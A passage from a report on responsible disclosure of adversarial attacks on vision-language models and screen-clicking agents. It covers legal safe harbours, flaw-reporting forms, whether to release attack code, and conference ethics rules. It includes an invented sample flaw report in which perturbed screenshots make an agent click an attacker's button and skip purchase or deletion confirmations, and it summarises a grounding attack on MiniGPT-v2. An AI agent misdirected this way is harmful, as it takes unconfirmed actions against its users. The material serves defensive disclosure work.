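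HackerOne has since tried to solve the problem by contract, launching a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also promises to support the researcher if a third party makes a legal claim over the authorised work. According to HackerOne's documentation, the protection explicitly covers robustness problems, so it fits a grounding attack better than older promises about websites and servers.

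HackerOne's AI safe harbour has three gaps. Companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research applies by default to new programmes. Adopting the AI version doesn't expand the list of products that researchers may test. It also covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so if a shop runs its assistant on another company's model, the shop's safe harbour does not bind the model's provider.

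Companies' positions also change quickly. Anthropic moved its vulnerability reports to a new bounty programme in May 2026. Its record for the closed programme (Anthropic, 2026) lists the older safe harbour as adopted and leaves the AI safe harbour blank, but researchers cannot infer the new programme's terms from it. Researchers should save a dated copy of the rules they tested under. It is somewhat reassuring that Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that did not.

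In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers, not on the researchers who find flaws. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, starting in September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. From December 2027, they must also have a policy on coordinated disclosure. A laboratory demonstration alone would not trigger the 24-hour duty, because nobody has exploited the flaw maliciously. The Act would generally cover an agent installed on a computer, but a service offered only through a website may fall outside it.

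### A shared system for reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups, makes the most developed proposal for improving how AI flaws are reported. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the paper calls for a standard reporting form, legal protection for researchers who follow stated rules of engagement, reward programmes that cover more than security, and a centre that passes reports to every organisation affected.

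The group prefers the word "flaw" to "vulnerability" because it wants companies to accept reports of safety and trustworthiness problems too. A security team may not regard a misdirected click caused by a grounding weakness as a vulnerability, but the developer still needs to know about it.

By late 2026, parts of this system existed. The group has published its form for anyone to use, although OpenAI and Anthropic still have their own. HackerOne's safe harbour, which the company says is in line with the paper's recommendations, provides much of the proposed legal protection where companies adopt it. OpenAI's safety programme and Anthropic's model safety bounty both cover more than conventional security, but OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, and Anthropic selects its participants.

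The coordination centre has made the least visible progress. Under the proposal, it would receive a report and send it to model developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies, then to the public after a delay. It would also set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. No organisation appears to perform this role for AI flaws in general, though computer emergency response teams coordinate some disclosures that involve several vendors.

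A centre would help most with the kind of flaw Gao and colleagues studied. A small academic team can't find every product that uses a public encoder, and companies may be more willing to tell a trusted intermediary which models they use. But collecting working attacks against many products in one place would make the centre an attractive target for theft. It could reduce that risk by holding only descriptions and success rates while researchers keep the attack code. It would also offer limited help to people who run downloaded copies and never register with anyone.

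### A sample report

The sample below follows the form's general outline, with system details, dates, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy concerned and statistics on how often the flaw occurs. It adds a few entries relevant to grounding. The company, product and results are invented.

| Entry | Sample text |
|---|---|
| System | ExampleAgent 3, web version, standard settings, screenshots of 1,280 by 800 pixels |
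| Dates | Tests on 3–5 November 2026; report sent on 10 November 2026 |
| Summary | Small changes to a screenshot can make the agent choose a different button from the one its user requested. |
| Attacker's access | The research team computed the changes on four open models. It did not know ExampleAgent's parameters. |
| How often it happens | On 200 screenshots, the agent chose the attacker's button 31 times with the attack, 3 times with random noise of the same size, and twice with no changes. The 95% range for the attack is about 11% to 21%. |
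| Repeatability | Ten of the 31 altered screenshots misdirected the agent in at least 18 of 20 further runs. |
| Possible harm | In six cases, the chosen button would have completed a purchase or deleted a file. The agent's request for confirmation did not appear, because it had planned a harmless action. |
| Policy concerned | ExampleAgent is supposed to ask its user before every purchase or deletion. |
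| Limits of the test | The changes covered the whole screenshot. The team has not tested changes confined to an advertisement, or a live website. No purchase or deletion took place. |
| Steps to reproduce | The ten most reliable screenshots are attached with the user's instructions, the expected clicks and complete logs. The team will share the attack code through an encrypted channel on request. |
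| Possible protection | Have separate software request confirmation whenever a click would buy or delete something. A slight blur reduced the 31 successes to 9, but lowered accuracy on normal screenshots from 84% to 79%. |
| Others affected | The attack also worked on three open models. Their developers received a similar report on the same day. |
| Publication | The team plans to publish on 8 February 2027, after 90 days. It would welcome a reply by 24 November and is willing to test a fix. |

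If the report doesn't compare the attack with random noise, an engineer could reasonably reply that the product sometimes clicks the wrong thing and the company already knows it. Stating the attack's limits is just as important. If the researchers don't mention that the attack needs control of the whole screen, a security team that discovers this later will trust the rest of the report less.

Gao and colleagues could have completed much of this form from their 2024 experiment. For the rest, they would have needed a random-noise comparison, repeated runs and a test on at least one other model, all of which they could have done in the laboratory.

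## Deciding what the paper releases and what its ethics statement says

After developers receive a private report, researchers still have to decide how much of the attack to publish. A paper can contain anything from a warning that a weakness exists to a program that exploits it.

### From a warning to a working attack

The table runs roughly from the least usable material to the most usable.

| Released | What defenders gain | What an attacker saves | When holding it back is reasonable |
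|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | A warning, and a reason to limit what the model may do | The trouble of having the idea | During the developer's notice period |
| Aggregate results | A sense of how urgent the problem is | Time wasted on models that resist the attack | When they rank named products that have no remedy yet |
| The method | Enough to rebuild the attack and test a defence | Most of the research | When one detail matters only against an unprotected product |
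| Example images | A quick check of their own system | Almost everything, if the files work on a live product | Whenever the files work on a live product |
| Code | An exact test and a fair comparison with other attacks | The programming | When the attack needs little skill or access and no remedy exists |
| A ready-made attack | Little that the code does not already provide | Nearly all the work | Almost always |

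The hardest decision is whether to release example images. A screenshot altered to mislead a model carrying out one particular instruction is of little use to anyone else. But a violent photograph altered so that a content filter no longer recognises it as violent is a ready-to-use attack, because anyone who has the file can upload it.

Printing a picture in a paper usually shrinks and compresses it, which would probably ruin a perturbation meant to steer clicks. But attacks on image descriptions can survive compression, so a printed figure might still work as an attack. Researchers can avoid this by printing a cleaned example. For a grounding attack, they can print the original screenshot and mark where the model should have clicked and where it did click. This shows readers the failure without giving them the altered pixels.

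A team could avoid pointing attackers to the weakest product by publishing only the range of success rates across the services it tested and privately giving each provider its own figure. But customers then couldn't find out whether the service they use is among the weakest.

Researchers have less choice about whether to disclose the method. NeurIPS does not require authors to release code, but it does require "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", and a paper that presents a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it. A team that wants to keep its method secret will therefore struggle to publish there. In practice, most teams choose between publishing the method alone and publishing it with code.

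### The argument over code

Lent and colleagues recommend releasing code "where appropriate" because security staff are busy sorting alerts and responding to incidents, while criminals can concentrate on whatever looks useful. They cite the security company Rapid7's finding that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities less than a day after disclosure. If a paper comes without code, defenders have to rebuild the attack before they can test anything, and attackers may benefit from the delay. More than a third of the papers in their survey fell short of this recommendation.

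The Rapid7 figure can also support the opposite conclusion, because people who attack within a day could readily use finished code. Mako is an automated break-in agent whose developers withheld its code for a similar reason.

A simple calculation helps to show when each side is right. Suppose defenders need $w$ days before they can start work on a new paper and $d$ days to rebuild the attack. Attackers start at once and need $a$ days to rebuild it. If released code works immediately for everyone, the attackers' head start is

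$$\text{without code: } w + d - a \qquad\qquad \text{with code: } w$$

Releasing code shortens the attackers' head start only if defenders take longer than attackers to rebuild the attack. With $w = 20$ days, if defenders need $d = 10$ days to rebuild it and attackers need $a = 5$, releasing the code cuts the head start from 25 days to 20. If defenders need 5 days and attackers need 10, it lengthens the head start from 15 days to 20. How busy defenders are mostly affects $w$, which code does not directly shorten, although a security team may find time for a one-hour test sooner than for a two-week project.

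The calculation leaves out people who would never rebuild the attack. Some are criminals who can't program, and others work at small companies with no security staff. Released code probably matters most to these two groups, and researchers rarely know which is larger.

Coding agents reduce both $a$ and $d$, so withholding code for an attack that a paper fully describes protects less than it used to. Even in 2024, withholding the code for Gao and colleagues' attack would have protected little, because they published their formulas and settings and used a standard optimisation method.

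A better reason to release code is that it makes results comparable. Differences in set-up may explain why three teams measured different success rates for the same earlier attack on GPT-5.4. Much of the code needed to resolve such discrepancies prepares the images, sends the questions and scores the answers, but doesn't carry out an attack.

Researchers can therefore release the scoring code at once and decide about the attack code separately. If the attack works only on an open research model, the case for releasing everything is fairly strong. If it works on live services, the team can share the attack code only on request until providers have had time to respond. But somebody then has to judge the requests, a researcher from a little-known institution may wait longer than one from a famous company, and one careless recipient can leak the files.

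Withholding also weakens the paper as evidence, because outsiders can't reproduce the result to check it. The researchers can let a few outsiders check it in confidence, and should claim less if no outsider has checked it.

### What four conferences require

The table covers most of the venues where a grounding attack might appear: the security conference USENIX Security, the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. It uses the 2027 rules for USENIX Security and ICLR, and the 2026 rules for NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review.

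| Venue | What authors must provide | Who considers the ethics | Rejection on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | An appendix on access to code and data; an ethics appendix is "strongly encouraged" | The paper's ordinary reviewers | Yes, at the discretion of the chairs and programme committee |
| ICLR | Acknowledgement of its code of ethics; a statement of up to one page is optional | Reviewers, who may raise possible violations | Yes, at any point |
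| NeurIPS | A checklist with questions on harm and safeguards; no separate section needed | Ethics reviewers, if somebody flags the paper | Yes, by the programme chairs in extreme cases |
| ACL Rolling Review | A checklist and a section on limitations; an ethics section is optional | An ethics committee, if somebody flags the paper | Yes, including for failing to address legitimate concerns |

All four can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but none requires a separate ethics section. The two sentences that Gao and colleagues wrote in 2024 would still meet ICLR's formal requirements for an ethics statement, and so would omitting the statement.

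USENIX Security has changed its policy the most. In 2025 it made ethics sections mandatory, which many authors did not expect. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) reports that this led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, mainly for missing sections. For 2026, USENIX required authors to attest that they had considered the ethics of their work and of their plans after publication, and to include an appendix of up to one page. The chairs could reject a paper without full review if the statements were missing or inadequate. For 2027, the appendix is optional again.

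Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the security research community, and several warned that too much regulation would produce mere compliance, with people asking a language model to write the ethics section. If the section is optional, though, researchers may skip it. USENIX now expects established research approaches to need only limited ethical analysis, so that authors and reviewers can concentrate on new or substantial risks. Adversarial perturbations are an established approach, so an author could easily treat a paper that uses them to make an agent press a payment button as routine, even though that risk is fairly new.

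NeurIPS (2026) gives the most direct advice on telling developers. Authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owners. This advice works well for a large provider with a published policy but poorly for a downloadable model whose developers have no such policy.

ICLR says in its code of ethics that researchers should disclose a system's potential problems to "any party that may deploy the system". The code dates from 2020 and covers workshops, so it applied when Gao and colleagues presented their paper at one. But the disclosure guidance may cover only systems the researchers built themselves. If it also covers other people's models, most attack papers don't report enough disclosure to meet it.

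ACL Rolling Review has the most relevant checklist. It asks every author whether the paper discusses potential risks, and names adversarial attacks as an example. It also suggests remedies, including controlled access to models and "providing defenses in addition to attacks". Authors may answer no if they explain why, but a misleading answer can lead to rejection without review. The same penalty applies to a paper with no limitations section, but not to one with no ethics section.

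In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain that most papers flagged for ethics review arrive with no reason given. They tell reviewers to name a specific problem and not to request a review just because a section is missing. Ordinary reviewers can also reject a paper over ethical concerns, and ACL's ethics committee says in its *ethical review recommendations* that the committee's existence should not discourage them from doing so.

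Papers flagged for ethics review at NeurIPS usually receive advice. NeurIPS (2026) describes this review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Ethics reviewers suggest ways to reduce harm, and the programme committee makes the decision. In the rare cases where it rejected papers for gross violations, it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

### When a submission becomes public

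Conferences also differ in when outsiders can read a submission, which matters a great deal for an attack that developers have not yet fixed.

ICLR makes rejected papers public along with accepted ones, and authors cannot delete a paper they withdraw after the deadline. Researchers who have found a dangerous weakness should therefore report it well before they submit. Code also becomes public if authors upload it with the paper or link to it in the text. They can avoid this by posting the link later in a comment that only the reviewers and area chairs can read.

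In 2023, ICLR ran a separate ethics review and gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. This is a sensible use of limited time for deciding what the conference endorses, but it does less to prevent misuse, since an attacker can learn from a poorly written paper that was rejected.

NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if its authors ask it to, within two weeks of the decision.

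USENIX offers the most useful arrangements for a team that needs time. Authors can give reviewers code that they don't intend to publish, and USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for keeping it private. Reviewers must treat the files as confidentially as the paper. Authors can also ask to delay publication of an accepted paper until the conference opens on 11 August 2027. For a paper accepted in the first cycle, with a final deadline of 14 January, that adds nearly seven months, more than twice the usual 90 days' notice. Authors may tell vendors about the weakness in the meantime, so anonymous review is not a reason to keep it from them.

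### A fuller statement for the 2024 paper

The version below keeps the commitments in Gao and colleagues' original statement and adds what a reader would need to act. Square brackets mark facts missing from the paper.

> We ran all experiments in the laboratory, on the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-v2 and photographs from three public datasets. We did not test any deployed product. Someone who knows this model's parameters can alter an image slightly and cut the share of objects it locates correctly from about 81% to 23%. They can also make it place about 62% of objects in one box in the corner of the image. We tested no other model, so we do not know whether the altered images would work on one whose parameters the attacker lacks. Models with the same vision encoder, including [names of models and products], may share the weakness. The likely misuse is to make a program act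 on the wrong object, which could harm people who use software that clicks on a screen or who work near a robot that picks things up. We have not shown that the attack works on screens or through a camera. We reported the weakness to [names of developers] on [date], and they replied that [response, and any fix]. We are publishing the formulas and settings because [reason]. We are withholding [code, altered images or nothing] because [reason]. Researchers and developers can request access from [contact]. We did not test a defence. Until someone does, people who use this model should not let a location it gives trigger a payment, a deletion or a physical movement without a separate check.

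This statement is about 240 words, well within ICLR's one-page limit. Its first two paragraphs rest almost entirely on facts already in the paper. The passage on misuse and the advice to users are judgements. They are easier to make now that screen agents are common, but robots that act on what they see were a foreseeable use in 2024.

The researchers could have filled most of the blanks in a few minutes, but they could complete the fourth paragraph only if they had contacted somebody. If they had not, they could still write "We have not told the developers, because" and give the reason. Readers could then judge that reason instead of wondering whether anyone had considered the question.

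Listing every model that uses the same encoder also gives attackers a list of targets. Researchers worried about this can describe the group publicly and name the products only in private reports. Users of an unnamed product then have to ask its provider whether it belongs to the group.

### Questions for a reviewer

Some checklists can't separate a risky attack paper from a harmless one. Lent and colleagues examined a 2023 checklist for language research by Kaffee and colleagues, with questions such as whether anyone could use the work for military purposes or to harm a group of people. For security research, they point out, the answer will typically be yes. A reviewer learns more from questions whose answers differ from paper to paper:

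1. What did the experiment touch? The reviewer should compare the statement with the methods section, especially if the researchers queried a live service.
2. Who could the attack harm, apart from the owner of the tested model? USENIX advised authors in its 2025 guidelines to consider everyone affected, "not just the most obvious stakeholder".
3. What did the researchers have that a real attacker would lack? Examples are the model's parameters, control of the whole screen and the user's exact instruction.
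4. Did the attack work on a second model, or after ordinary compression? If nobody tested this, the abstract and conclusion should not imply that it did.
5. Which developers know, since when, and what did they reply?
6. What does each released item let defenders do that a less usable item would not?
7. If the researchers are withholding something, has anyone outside the team checked it?
8. What can a person who relies on such a model do before a fix exists?

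An unsatisfactory answer is usually a reason to ask for changes. The authors can add a sentence on transfer in an afternoon, and they can still report the attack to a developer while the paper is under review. Rejection makes more sense if they tested on people or services without permission, or insist on releasing a working attack on a live product whose provider doesn't know about the attack. A reviewer should also accept an honest but unflattering answer, because if authors are penalized for admitting that they told nobody, the next team will leave the subject out.

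Reviewers sometimes have conflicting duties. Lent and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Kohno and colleagues in which a reviewer employed by a software company reads an anonymous paper that reveals a severe flaw in the company's product. Telling the employer would protect customers but break the confidentiality of the review. The problem largely disappears if the authors have already reported the flaw. If they haven't, the reviewer can ask them to do so through the chair handling the paper.

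Length is a poor guide to whether a statement means anything. Ran and Zhao needed only a few words to say what their experiment did not touch, while a language model can produce a full page of concern that commits nobody to anything. These signs are more reliable:

- **Raising awareness is the only benefit.** Lent and colleagues found this justification widely accepted in the field. It means little unless the authors say who should become aware of what, and what those people could then do.
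- **No affected party has a name.** "Practitioners" and "society" can't install a filter or change a setting.
- **The authors describe how people should use the attack, but not what they released.** Writing that a tool is for authorised testing does not restrict who can download it.
- **The defence is left to others.** Many attack papers end with the hope that the work will inspire more robust models. A test of one cheap filter would be worth more.
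- **The statement would fit any other attack paper.** If a reviewer could move it from a paper on misplaced boxes to one on stolen training data without changing a word, the authors have probably not thought about the attack in front of them.
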